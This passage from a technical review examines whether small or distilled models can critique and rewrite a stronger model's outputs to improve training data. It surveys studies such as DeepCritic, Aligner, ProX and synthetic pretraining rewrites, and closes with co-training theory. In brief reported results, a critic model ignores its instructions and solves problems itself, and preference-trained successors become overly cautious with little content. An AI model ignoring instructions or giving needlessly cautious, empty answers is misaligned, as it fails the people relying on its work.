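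A developer can also try to revise only the drafts that need it. Zhang trained a classifier to decide, from features of the first answer, whether a model should revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On the causal reasoning test, however, the classifier stopped Qwen3-Coder-30B from making revisions that would have raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that the test questions were kept separate from the classifier's development. Training the classifier also required questions with known answers, which filtering by agreement does not need.

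### Separating criticism from correction

Revision involves finding an error and repairing it, and different models can do the two jobs. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the rates accordingly:

$$f = r_d\,r_p, \qquad b = \phi\,\rho.$$

Here *r<sub>d</sub>* is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, and *r<sub>p</sub>* is the share of those flagged answers that the rewrite corrects. *φ* is the share of right answers that the critic flags, and *ρ* is the share of those flagged answers that the rewrite makes wrong. If the weaker model only criticises and the teacher rewrites its own work, the teacher can correct errors that the critic could not. It may also keep a right answer that the critic wrongly flagged.

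But this doesn't help when the teacher lacks the knowledge. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* notes that if a model never learned an obscure chemical's identity, telling it that its answer is wrong will almost never produce the right one. A critic that could only object to an answer would have the same difficulty correcting a teacher that has wrongly learned that 1900 was a leap year.

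Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, provide the most encouraging evidence for this division of labour. They trained a critic with 7 billion parameters to examine the work of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times its size. The large model first got 385 of the 500 MATH-500 problems right, and got 410 right after revising the solutions that the critic had marked as wrong. It fixed 35 of its 115 errors and broke 10 of its right answers, a fix rate of 30.4% and a break rate of 2.6%. Before the critic was trained for this task, its comments made the results worse, and the large model fixed 8 answers but broke 12.

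The trained critic's fix rate is almost the same as in the worked case, but its break rate is about half as high, so the break-even accuracy rises to 92%. At the same rates, revising the answers of the running example's teacher would fix about 30 and break about 23, raising the number of correct answers from 900 to 907.

The critic had also learned from the model it criticised. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the 4,500 long critiques used in the first stage of the critic's training. Yang and colleagues kept only critiques whose verdicts matched human labels on every step of a solution, then trained the critic further on about 40,700 human-labelled examples. So a distilled model can help correct its teacher, but this one also learned a great deal from human labels that it could not have learned from the teacher's outputs alone. The experiment did not train a successor on the corrected answers.

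Critics sometimes solve the problem instead of only criticizing the answer. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the critic, the large model's accuracy rose to 83.4%, slightly above the 82.0% it reached with Yang and colleagues' own critic. But the distilled model often ignored its instructions and wrote out a solution in its comments. Yang and colleagues report that result separately because it partly measures the critic's own ability to solve the problems.

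### How much do weak comments add?

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also has a weak model comment and a strong one revise. On GPQA and IF-Eval, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) commented and Phi-4 (14 billion) revised. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B commented on Qwen3-8B's work. The comments could be general, such as a suggestion to check for a missing condition.

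The results use a measure called *pass@k*. A model makes *k* attempts at a question and gets credit if at least one is right. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@16, in per cent:

| | GPQA | IF-Eval | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 50.5 / 83.8 | 61.6 / 77.8 | 71.7 / 86.7 |
| With the weak model's comments | 52.0 / 90.4 | 72.1 / 90.8 | 75.0 / 90.0 |
| With the best comment | 51.5 / 92.4 | 73.8 / 90.9 | – |
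| With a random comment | 52.0 / 87.4 | 71.3 / 88.5 | – |
| With the worst comment | 51.5 / 83.3 | 68.3 / 88.0 | – |

For the last three rows, Jin and colleagues took one comment from the earlier runs and reused it for all of the strong model's attempts at the same question. The "best" comment was one that had accompanied a change from a wrong answer to a right one, if such a comment existed, and the "worst" was one that had accompanied a change from right to wrong. They needed the correct answers to choose these comments.

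The large GPQA gain at pass@16 is useful only to someone who can pick the right answer out of 16. A developer building a dataset without an answer key usually has to keep one answer per question, so the 1.5-point gain at pass@1 is the better guide. On AIME the gain was two problems out of 60. Only IF-Eval shows a large improvement on a single attempt. Its instructions cover things like length and format, where a weak critic might notice faults.

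The controls show that the content of a comment matters. On GPQA with four attempts, the worst comments reduced the score from 74.8% to 68.2%, while the best raised it to 80.3%. But on IF-Eval, the strong model still scored well above its starting score even with the worst comments, so much of that improvement may have come from making a second attempt. Jin and colleagues did not test the strong model revising its answer without a comment, so their results cannot separate the effect of the comments from the effect of a second attempt.

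Comments can also raise the break rate by misleading the model. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only the program and the task, and 100 when also given supporting material from another model.

Jin and colleagues then used the weak model's comments to train the strong model to answer without a comment more as it would with one. This part of the experiment tests how the reviser affects the successor, which here is the original strong model after training. Phi-4's average score on IF-Eval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. In a separate run on science questions, the score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end.

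In this training, the strong model learned from a weak model's comment only if the comment was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The correctness check removed cases where a comment led the strong model to a wrong final answer, an error that a closed loop cannot detect. Without a run that used the same check but no weak comments, it is hard to say how much the comments contributed.

### When the reviser has the answers

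In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the weaker reviser the true answers. Their method, Critique-GRPO, adds revisions to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and earns a reward for correct answers. If every attempt fails, a reviser rewrites the failed solutions, and the method adds some of the rewrites to the training data, choosing correct ones first. Because it revises only when every attempt has failed, the method cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one.

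In most of the experiments, the model revised its own work. In one, Qwen3-8B was instead trained on rewrites by Qwen3-8B-Base, a weaker model. It averaged 65.55% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.75% for reinforcement learning without rewrites and 66.29% when Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions itself with the same access to the answers. The weaker reviser therefore provided most of the benefit of self-revision, but both revisers had the answers, and the reward was also based on them.

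Knowing the answer is not always enough to produce a good solution. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Base to retry questions it still failed after reinforcement learning. It solved 7.1% when told only that its solution was wrong, 6.9% when also given the correct answer, and 55.4% when given a step-by-step critique of its reasoning. A small critic can write such critiques well enough for training. When Yang and colleagues' 7B critic supplied them for Critique-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Base finished with an average of 47.98%, compared with 47.08% when GPT-4o supplied them.

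### Using the weaker model's mistakes

A weaker model can also help by supplying examples of errors, without judging or rewriting anything. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong solutions from small Qwen models and had GPT-4o-mini explain the errors in each. They then included five of these examples in the prompt when giving Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a new problem. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 84.0%, compared with 80.5% with five correctly solved examples. Sampling five answers and taking a vote gave 83.2% and cost more. The advantage over voting was statistically significant on MATH but not on GSM8K or three sets of competition problems.

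Most of the improvement came from the explanations. The full method averaged 59.9% over four benchmarks, while the small models' wrong solutions without explanations averaged 57.3%, barely above the 56.8% for ordinary solved examples. Matching the examples to the right kind of mistake also helped, since shuffling the labels reduced the score to 57.8%.

Wu and colleagues chose the examples by counting which kinds of mistake the small models made most often, such as misapplying a formula or skipping a step. The ranking was very similar for the 72-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.91, but much less similar for models from different families, at 0.43 to 0.46. A small model is therefore a good guide to the kinds of mistake a larger model from the same family will make. The similarity also suggests that the small model may be poor at spotting those mistakes, although two models can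 make the same kinds of mistake on different questions.

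## Why do small rewriting models often improve training data?

Many faults in training text have little to do with whether an answer is right. An answer can be curt, rude or badly laid out, and a web page can bury two useful paragraphs under menus and advertisements. Small models can repair many of these faults, so they have a better record as revisers than the counts of answers they fix and break might suggest. Their record is strongest for form and safety, with much less evidence that they correct facts. In the largest experiments, people supplied most of the facts.

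### Form

Liu and colleagues sorted the human edits behind their reviser, CoachLM, by the main change each one made. The experts revised 2,301 responses:

| Main change | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Added explanations, angles or reasoning | 43.7% |
| Rewrote for fluency, relevance or logic | 24.5% |
| Adjusted layout or tone | 23.3% |
| Corrected facts, calculations or common-sense errors | 6.7% |
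| Other, including safety | 1.9% |

Only about one edit in fifteen corrected something false. CoachLM, which has 6 billion parameters, did best when it trained on only the most heavily edited 30% of the examples, about 700. It then lengthened the average response in the full dataset from 44 words to 143.

To test how the revision affects a successor model, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a LLaMA model on the original data and another on the revised data. A judge model compared each copy's answers to 150 questions with reference answers written or edited by people. Counting ties as half a win, the win rate was 48.0% with the original data and 67.7% with the revised data. Human reviewers, who did not know which model wrote each answer, found a smaller improvement, from 58.6 to 64.3 on a 100-point scale.

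The experts' edits explain only part of this. CoachLM started from ChatGLM2, which had already gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues trained on all the edits, a reviser built on ChatGLM2 led to a win rate of 56.7%, compared with 49.3% for one built on plain LLaMA, which was barely better than no revision. Much of what the reviser passed on probably came from ChatGLM2's earlier training.

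Adding explanations is risky when the draft is wrong. In one case, an evaluator found that CoachLM had expanded on an invented claim as if it were true.

### Safety

Safety edits can be even easier, because a warning or polite refusal is often acceptable and takes little knowledge of the subject to write. Ji and colleagues built the best-known reviser of this kind, Aligner, in 2024.

Ji and colleagues started with about 27,000 questions, had a range of open models answer them, and assembled corrections for about 50,000 answers. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The remaining 23% were presumably answers that already met the guidelines, which the team left unchanged. They prompted GPT-4 to neutralise harmful content with as few changes as possible and without adding information. The annotators wrote a harmless answer first and then a helpful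 one.

Aligner learns to predict the corrected answer *y<sub>c</sub>* from the question *x* and the original answer *y<sub>o</sub>*. Training minimises

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right],$$

where *μ<sub>φ</sub>* is the reviser and *φ* its parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning would leave out *y<sub>o</sub>*. A warm-up stage comes before this, in which the target is simply the original answer, so the reviser first learns to copy and only then learns when to depart from the copy. That is a sensible order for a reviser of strong drafts, which has to keep its break rate low.

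Ji and colleagues made versions of Aligner with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and ran each on the answers of 11 models. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter version changed the answers of GPT-4 and of Alpaca-7B, an early open model of about the same size. The first three rows give wins minus losses against the unrevised answers, as a percentage of all comparisons, and the other rows give the reported percentage improvement.

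| | GPT-4 | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +27.7 | +99.4 |
| Helpfulness | +18.6 | +34.9 |
| Harmlessness | +25.8 | +47.0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | −1.2 | +11.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | +0.1 | +9.4 |

Aligner made GPT-4's answers warmer and safer but no more truthful. The other two versions lowered GPT-4's truthfulness by 0.5% and 0.2%. Aligner improved Alpaca-7B's answers on every measure, perhaps because it had learned some things from GPT-4's corrections that GPT-4 already knew but Alpaca-7B didn't.

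The edits fit this reading. In one example, a parent complains that their daughter watched forbidden videos, and Alpaca-7B recommends taking away her tablet. Aligner's revision is kinder, acknowledging the parent's anger and suggesting an honest conversation, but it adds no new facts.

GPT-4 also did most of the judging, and a judge may favour text that resembles its own. This bias was probably small, because human evaluators who compared answers without knowing their source gave the 2-billion-parameter Aligner similar scores. For example, they found a 25.4% improvement in the harmlessness of GPT-4's answers, while GPT-4 found 29.2%. Longer answers don't explain all of the improvement either, since Aligner shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's answers by about a quarter on average and the judge still preferred the shortened versions.

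Ji and colleagues also had GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers. This improved helpfulness by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%, compared with 17.5% and 26.9% for Aligner. The small reviser outperformed the strong model on harmlessness edits, which it had been specially trained to make.

### Training a stronger model on the revisions

Ji and colleagues then tested the link from reviser to successor by training models on Aligner's revisions in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the successor learns to reproduce the revised answer. The other two methods use the draft and the revision as a pair and treat the revision as the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on such pairs and then trains the successor to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the successor on the pairs without a separate reward model. The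 figures are again wins minus losses, here against the successor before training and averaged over two sets of questions:

| Successor | Reviser | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| | | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| | | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| | | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
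| | | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | Aligner-13B | SFT | +8.2% | +61.6% |

Every run made the successor safer, and supervised fine-tuning also made it more helpful. But RLHF and DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model much less helpful, because it began giving cautious answers with little content. Training on pairs pushes a model towards whatever separates the better answer from the worse one. If the most common difference is caution, the successor can become more cautious than the revisions. Supervised fine-tuning is less prone to this because it trains the model to imitate the revised answers, which doesn't push it beyond them.

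The last row is weaker evidence than it appears that a small reviser can improve a model five times its size. Ji and colleagues describe a method in which the reviser corrects the strong model's own answers, but according to the note beneath their results, Alpaca-7B wrote the drafts. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore learned from improved versions of a much weaker model's answers. The teacher and successor were the same model only in the 7-billion-parameter runs.

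The questions also came from Aligner's training set, so for some of them the reviser may have been repeating corrections it had memorized from GPT-4 or the annotators. Ji and colleagues did not train a successor on the unrevised drafts, which would have separated the effect of the revision from that of further training. The table does show that a small model can pass on a preference for safer answers to a larger one, though the preference originally came from people and GPT-4.

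*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has the small model correct the strong model's answer as it is being written, one sentence at a time. The strong model then continues from the corrected sentence. A reviser with 2 billion parameters improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by up to 41.2% and its harmlessness by up to 36.0%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Helpfulness began to fall after many corrections, as the answers became too wordy.

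On mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter reviser raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5%. A reviser built on Llama3-70B-Instruct did only slightly better, raising it by 3.6% after 15 sentences and 4.1% after 20. Lou and colleagues think the strong model still does most of the reasoning, so the reviser only has to catch a bad step rather than finish the solution. GPT-4, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat and Llama3-70B-Instruct wrote the corrections used to train the revisers, so the 8-billion-parameter reviser learned partly from the model it was correcting, as in the loop, but also from two others. Lou and colleagues used it to improve answers as the strong model wrote them and did not train a successor on the results.

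### Noise

A model that revises web pages mostly has to recognise rubbish, so *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) limits a small reviser to a few editing commands. Its system, ProX, has Llama-3 models annotate sample pages with these commands, then trains a model with as few as 0.3 billion parameters to issue them. The small model can keep or drop a whole page. Within a page, it can keep a passage, delete some of its lines, or replace one string with another. A separate program carries out the commands.

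The reviser is a distilled model, but it never writes whole paragraphs, so it has few chances to insert a plausible falsehood. When it does harm the data, it usually does so by deleting a useful line. Zhou and colleagues also limited how much text the annotations could remove.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on raw web text, then trained it on Llama-3's annotations to revise that text. A new model of the same size, trained from scratch on the revised text, scored 2.5% higher on average than the one trained on raw text. Revising 60 billion tokens took about 192 GPU-hours. The reviser was no more capable than the new model, and almost all the skill it added came from Llama-3.

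RefineX, a 2025 system that also trains a small reviser on a larger model's edits, narrows the reviser's choices further. The larger model cleans a page freely, software compares the result with the original, and the small model learns only the deletions. It therefore doesn't learn the rewordings that the larger model makes while cleaning.

The same restrictions would limit damage to a teacher's answers, but they also limit repairs. A reviser that can only delete could remove the answer that February 1900 had 29 days, but could not correct it to 28. Deleting answers makes a dataset more accurate only if the reviser deletes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and a reviser that shares the teacher's error has no basis for deleting this one.

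### How large does a rewriter need to be?

Other systems let the small model rewrite pages freely, as textbook passages, lists of questions or summaries. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) had three Llama models each produce 10 billion tokens of rewritten web text. They mixed each set with 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text and trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on each mixture. Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was 45.5% without rewriting. It rose to 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion.

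In a comparison of rewriters from four model families, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score, at 59.6%, but its rewrites produced the best successor, at 49.9%. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and scored 66.6%, produced a successor that scored 49.5%. The successors' scores are close enough that their order may be due to chance, but the seven-point gap between these two rewriters made no visible difference to their successors.

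Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, put the threshold lower. They had Google's Gemma 3 models turn web pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions, and trained successors of several sizes on a half-and-half mixture with good web text. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, where the best existing web dataset gave a 1.2-billion-parameter successor 13.77:

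| Size of rewriter | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1.2B successor | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| Score of 6.2B successor | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest rewriter was too weak, but increasing the size beyond 1 billion parameters didn't reliably improve results further. Runs with different random seeds varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, and most of the differences to the right of the 1B column are within or close to that range.

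Part of the disagreement between the two experiments may come from the prompt. When Niklaus and colleagues used a more complicated prompt, which asks the rewriter to plan before it writes, the score rose from 13.72 with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter to 14.58 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The two groups also used different benchmarks and model families, and Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion parameters are not equivalent rewriters. In both experiments, the required size seems to depend on how hard the instructions are to follow. A model needs much less capability to follow them than to know more than the author of the text.

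A rewriter that follows instructions too uniformly can make training data worse. Niklaus and colleagues compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters, SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, on 1,000 rewrites each. All of Qwen 3's rewrites contained a full problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to variety, since 115 of Qwen 3's rewrites began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically for rewriting. Whatever the reason, unfinished solutions in the training data evidently don't lower scores on these benchmarks much, so a good score is weak evidence that the rewrites were correct.

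### Does rewriting only pass on the rewriter's knowledge?

The rewriters in these experiments were already trained, while most of the successors were trained from scratch, so the successors may simply have absorbed what the rewriters knew. Kim, Kotha and colleagues examined this possibility in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). They trained 300-million-parameter models on only 200 million tokens of web text. Models that small can't follow instructions reliably, so an outside model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, did the rewriting.

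With 32 rewrites of each page, the successor's loss on unseen web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the real text, so lower is better. Getting the same result without rewriting would have taken an estimated 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document raised that estimate to 1.64, and splitting each page into pieces and inserting generated explanations between them raised it to 1.80.

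Kim and colleagues made the successor five times larger and found that it gained more from the rewritten data. A more capable successor should have gained less if it were mainly absorbing the rewriter's knowledge. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got better at a factual task by training on its own rewrites of the source text. Neither result conflicts with the data processing inequality, because the facts were already in the original text and seeing them in several forms made them easier to learn.

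Another of their comparisons comes closer to a closed loop. They trained models on text that an earlier model of the same design, trained on the same pages, had generated freely. This improved a single model. They then averaged the predictions of many models, which removes random differences between training runs, and estimated the loss that ever larger groups would approach. This limit was 3.32 for models trained on self-generated text and 3.31 for ordinary models, so the self-generated text apparently added nothing beyond what averaging provides. Rewrites of real pages lowered the limit by at least 0.12, but they had both a real page to work from and a much larger outside model to do the work, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

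### Where the facts come from

In all of these web experiments, people wrote the original pages, and the successor was trained from scratch, so it had nearly everything to learn. In the loop, the teacher writes the original text and is often also the successor. The experiments on rewriter size therefore show that a small model can restate knowledge usefully, but not whether it can correct a stronger model's knowledge.

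Even preserving facts can be difficult. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite Portuguese web pages in four styles, then continued training LLaMA-2 7B on the results. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, rewriting good-quality educational pages raised the average score from 37.7 to 41.0. But on general knowledge, the model trained without rewrites scored higher (48.2 against 44.8). Almeida and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have distorted some facts. They ran each condition only once, so the result for this one category could be chance, but distorted facts would be expected to lower the general knowledge score.

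When Almeida and colleagues mixed rewritten poor pages only with the poor originals, the average rose only from about 35.2 to 35.8. Niklaus and colleagues reported more encouraging results with poor sources. Their model trained half on good pages and half on rewritten poor ones scored 12.99, while one trained entirely on good pages scored 11.82. The good pages in their mixture may have supplied what the poor pages lacked.

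Some of the improvement in Almeida and colleagues' study may come from variety alone, because the runs with rewrites had about 40 billion different tokens to learn from, while the runs without them repeated the same 10 billion four times. The benefit was much less clear with a 1.1-billion-parameter successor. In that case, training on untouched low-quality pages worked about as well as training on rewritten high-quality ones, with peak scores of 15.1 and 15.0, respectively.

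### Text that is easy for the successor to learn

Rewriting can also help by bringing a text closer to the way the successor already writes. Training lowers the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the next token of the text. Suppose an expert writes a correct answer in an unfamiliar style, and the model gives a typical token a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. If a rewrite keeps the meaning but uses the model's own style, and the probability rises to 0.8, the loss is 0.22. Training on the rewrite changes the model less, so this training is less likely to cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites other skills.

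*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this idea. The model rewrites a new task's reference answers in its own words, then trains on the rewrites. On mathematics, the method uses the original answer if the rewrite reaches a different result. Models trained this way learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better, and kept more of their general ability and safety training. The same model is both reviser and successor, and the facts come from the reference answers.

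The rewritten reference answers in *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* and the strong model's revised answers in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* both have this advantage because they are close to what the successor would have written.

A distilled reviser should benefit in the same way. It learned to write from the teacher, so its edits probably read like the teacher's own work and should cause little disruption when the teacher trains on them. Ji and colleagues make a similar argument for Aligner. Preference data from other models can drift away from what the successor writes, and a reward model trained on such data then misjudges the successor's answers. Revisions of the successor's own drafts stay closer to what it writes.

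The successor learns nothing from text it can already predict completely. If it predicts that February 1900 had 29 days, the correct number, 28, must be improbable to it. Ideally, the reviser would keep the familiar wording and change only the error. A rewrite that also keeps the error is the easiest for the successor to learn.

Harder text sometimes teaches a model more. When Kim and colleagues joined a page to its rewrites, the successor learned more if the original came last. They suspect that reconstructing a detailed page from looser versions is harder, and more useful as training, than loosening a detailed page. A familiar style helps the successor learn, but the content still has to be somewhat unpredictable.

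### A weaker generator in the first round

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an early large-scale case of a weaker model producing a stronger one's training data. For the first round of instruction training, NVIDIA generated data with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Mistral, and used the data to train an unfinished version of its own 340-billion-parameter model. The trained model outperformed Mixtral, so NVIDIA used it to generate the data for the next round, which trained a more advanced version. NVIDIA concluded that a model's performance is not limited by that of the model that generates its training data.

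The larger model had already learned more than Mixtral from its pre-training text, and it mainly needed the generated data to learn how to use that knowledge in conversation. Mixtral wrote new material rather than revising a stronger model's drafts. NVIDIA also used about 20,000 examples with human annotations, roughly half of them to train a reward model that scored the generated answers. By the second round, the generator was an earlier version of the model in training, and the human annotations were one of the few inputs that did not come from a model.

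## What does co-training require of two models that teach each other?

A reviser can correct a stronger teacher's answers only where the reviser is right and the teacher is wrong. Researchers have studied a related problem, called *co-training*, since 1998. In co-training, two models take turns labelling data for each other, and the theory gives conditions under which both improve. A reviser that learned from its teacher breaks the strictest of these conditions but may partly meet some of the weaker ones.

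### Two views of a web page

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted a program to recognise kinds of university web page, such as course or faculty home pages. Labelling pages by hand took a lot of work, but unlabelled pages were plentiful. Each page had two descriptions, which they called *views*: the words on the page itself and the words in links to it from other pages. A page that contains "research interests" probably belongs to a faculty member, and so does a page that other people link to with the words "my advisor".

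A program can use either clue to learn the other. If it knows only the "my advisor" clue, it can collect the pages that links with that phrase point to, treat them as faculty pages, and learn which words are common on them. It can then use those words to find more faculty pages, and the links to the new pages supply more phrases to look for.

The theory makes two assumptions. One is that each view is *sufficient*, so that someone with enough labelled examples could learn to classify pages from either view alone. If *x*₁ is the text of a page, *x*₂ the text of the links to it and *y* its true label, there must be rules *f*₁ and *f*₂ such that

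$$f_1(x_1) = f_2(x_2) = y$$

for every page that can occur. The other assumption is that the views are *conditionally independent given the label*:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid y) = P(x_1\mid y)\,P(x_2\mid y).$$

Different people write a page and the links to it, so it is somewhat plausible that, once we know the page belongs to a faculty member, its text gives no further information about the wording of the links. At the opposite extreme, where the two views are identical, Blum and Mitchell note that unlabelled examples may give no useful information.

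They tested the method on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, where the task was to find course home pages. The two classifiers started with only 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier chose the page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not, and added them to a shared training set. The table gives the percentage of test pages that each classifier got wrong, averaged over five runs:

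| | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| After co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

Co-training halved the errors of the page classifier but barely helped the link classifier, perhaps because links contain so few words. (A program that always answered "no" would have been wrong on 22% of pages.)

### How mistakes turn into noise

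Independence matters because it keeps one model's mistakes from forming a pattern the other can learn. Suppose the page classifier mislabels 10% of faculty pages and passes its labels to a learner that sees only links. If the views are independent, the mistakes are spread evenly across every kind of link. Of 100 faculty pages with a "my advisor" link, about 90 arrive with the right label and 10 with the wrong one. Nothing in the links distinguishes those 10, so the learner associates "my advisor" links with faculty pages and can become more accurate than the labels it trained on.

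Blum and Mitchell proved a general version of this. Let *α* be the share of true positives that the first model labels negative, and *β* the share of true negatives that it labels positive. If the views are independent and the second model uses a method that can cope with random label noise, it can reach any desired accuracy as long as

$$\alpha + \beta < 1.$$

This only requires the first model to do better than guessing. A classifier that misses 60% of faculty pages and wrongly accepts 10% of other pages would qualify, because its two error rates add up to 0.7, which is less than 1. The second model needs more examples as this total approaches 1.

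If the two views are fully independent, almost the only labellings consistent across both are the correct one and its exact reverse. Unlabelled pages and a slight initial indication of which is correct are then enough to determine every label. Blum and Mitchell thought this result was so strong that it gave them a reason to doubt the independence assumption.

Real views often share some structure. Suppose one department uses an unusual page template that makes the page classifier miss all of its faculty, and links to those pages usually include the department's name. The link learner then gets the same wrong label every time the name appears. It will learn that the name indicates a non-faculty page, and more data will make it more confident in that mistake.

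### Expansion and disagreement

*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaced independence with a much weaker condition. For example, if page texts and link texts each fall into clusters, and each page cluster connects to only three link clusters, the two views are far from independent. But a label can still spread from one page cluster to three link clusters, from there to more page clusters, and eventually to the whole class, unless some group of clusters is cut off from the rest.

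*Expansion* rules out such isolated groups. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be any sets of positive examples that the two models might be confident about. For some fixed *ε* greater than zero,

$$P(\text{only one confident}) \ge \varepsilon\,\min\big[P(\text{both confident}),\,P(\text{neither confident})\big].$$

So until the models have covered the whole class, there are always examples on which one is confident and can teach the other. Expansion can hold even when the two views are nearly identical. In one example, the second view is a copy of the first with a single randomly chosen coordinate redrawn.

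With this weaker condition on the data, Balcan and colleagues need a stronger one on the models, which must never be confident and wrong. They also simulated co-training without this guarantee by letting between 0.1% and 10% of the connections join clusters of opposite classes. Correct labels spread quickly at first, and wrong labels followed a few rounds later. Accuracy rose until the wrong labels began to catch up, then fell.

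Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, do without views altogether. They consider any two classifiers that label randomly chosen examples for each other, and work out how often the two must disagree for both to improve. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates and *d* the share of examples on which they disagree. Model 2 can teach model 1 something only where they disagree, and at most *e*₂ of that disagreement is model 2's own fault. The remainder, *d* − *e*₂, is therefore a cautious estimate of what model 1 can learn. Their guarantee that both models improve requires

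$$d > \max\left[e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2,\; e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1\right].$$

The disagreement can come from different views, different learning methods or different settings. Two models that don't meet this threshold might still improve, since the proof covers the worst case, in which models choose examples at random instead of picking the ones they are most confident about.

Co-training also reduces the disagreement it depends on. Wang and Zhou show that as two models train on each other's labels, they become more alike and their error rates stabilize. Eventually the process becomes self-training, which they say is why co-trained models often stop improving after some rounds and then get worse.

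### Does a distilled reviser meet these conditions?

In co-training, one model also learns from another's labels, so a reviser is not ruled out just because it learned from the teacher. Whether it is suitable depends largely on what information it has access to.

The teacher that labels every year divisible by four a leap year gets only 1900 wrong among the 200 years from 1801 to 2000. Suppose a second model is trained on those labels, but its only input is whether 28 February and 1 March fell on consecutive days of the week. They did in 151 of the years, of which the teacher labelled 150 "not a leap year" and one "leap year". Because this input doesn't distinguish 1900 from the other 150 years, the second model treats the odd label as noise, learns the correct rule and can correct the teacher.

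An ordinary distilled reviser reads the same text as its teacher and learned its answers from that teacher, so by construction the two models lack the independence that co-training requires. If the teacher labels every year divisible by four as a leap year, its errors are consistent and the reviser can't average them out. The better the reviser learns from those labels, the more certain it is to label 1900 incorrectly as a leap year.

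It is less clear whether the data satisfy expansion. They might, since nearly identical views can satisfy it. But the models must also never be confident and wrong, and a model is confidently wrong on the inputs in its blind spot.

In the running example, the teacher is wrong on 10% of questions and the reviser on 30%. They could disagree on as few as 20% of questions, if the reviser repeats all the teacher's errors, or as many as 40%, if they share none. Under Wang and Zhou's disagreement condition, the reviser is guaranteed to improve if the two disagree on more than 25% of questions, but the teacher's guarantee requires more than 35%. The reviser's guarantee therefore holds if it repeats fewer than 75 of the teacher's 100 errors. The teacher's holds only if the reviser repeats fewer than 25, and even if their errors were independent, the reviser would repeat 30, which is too many.

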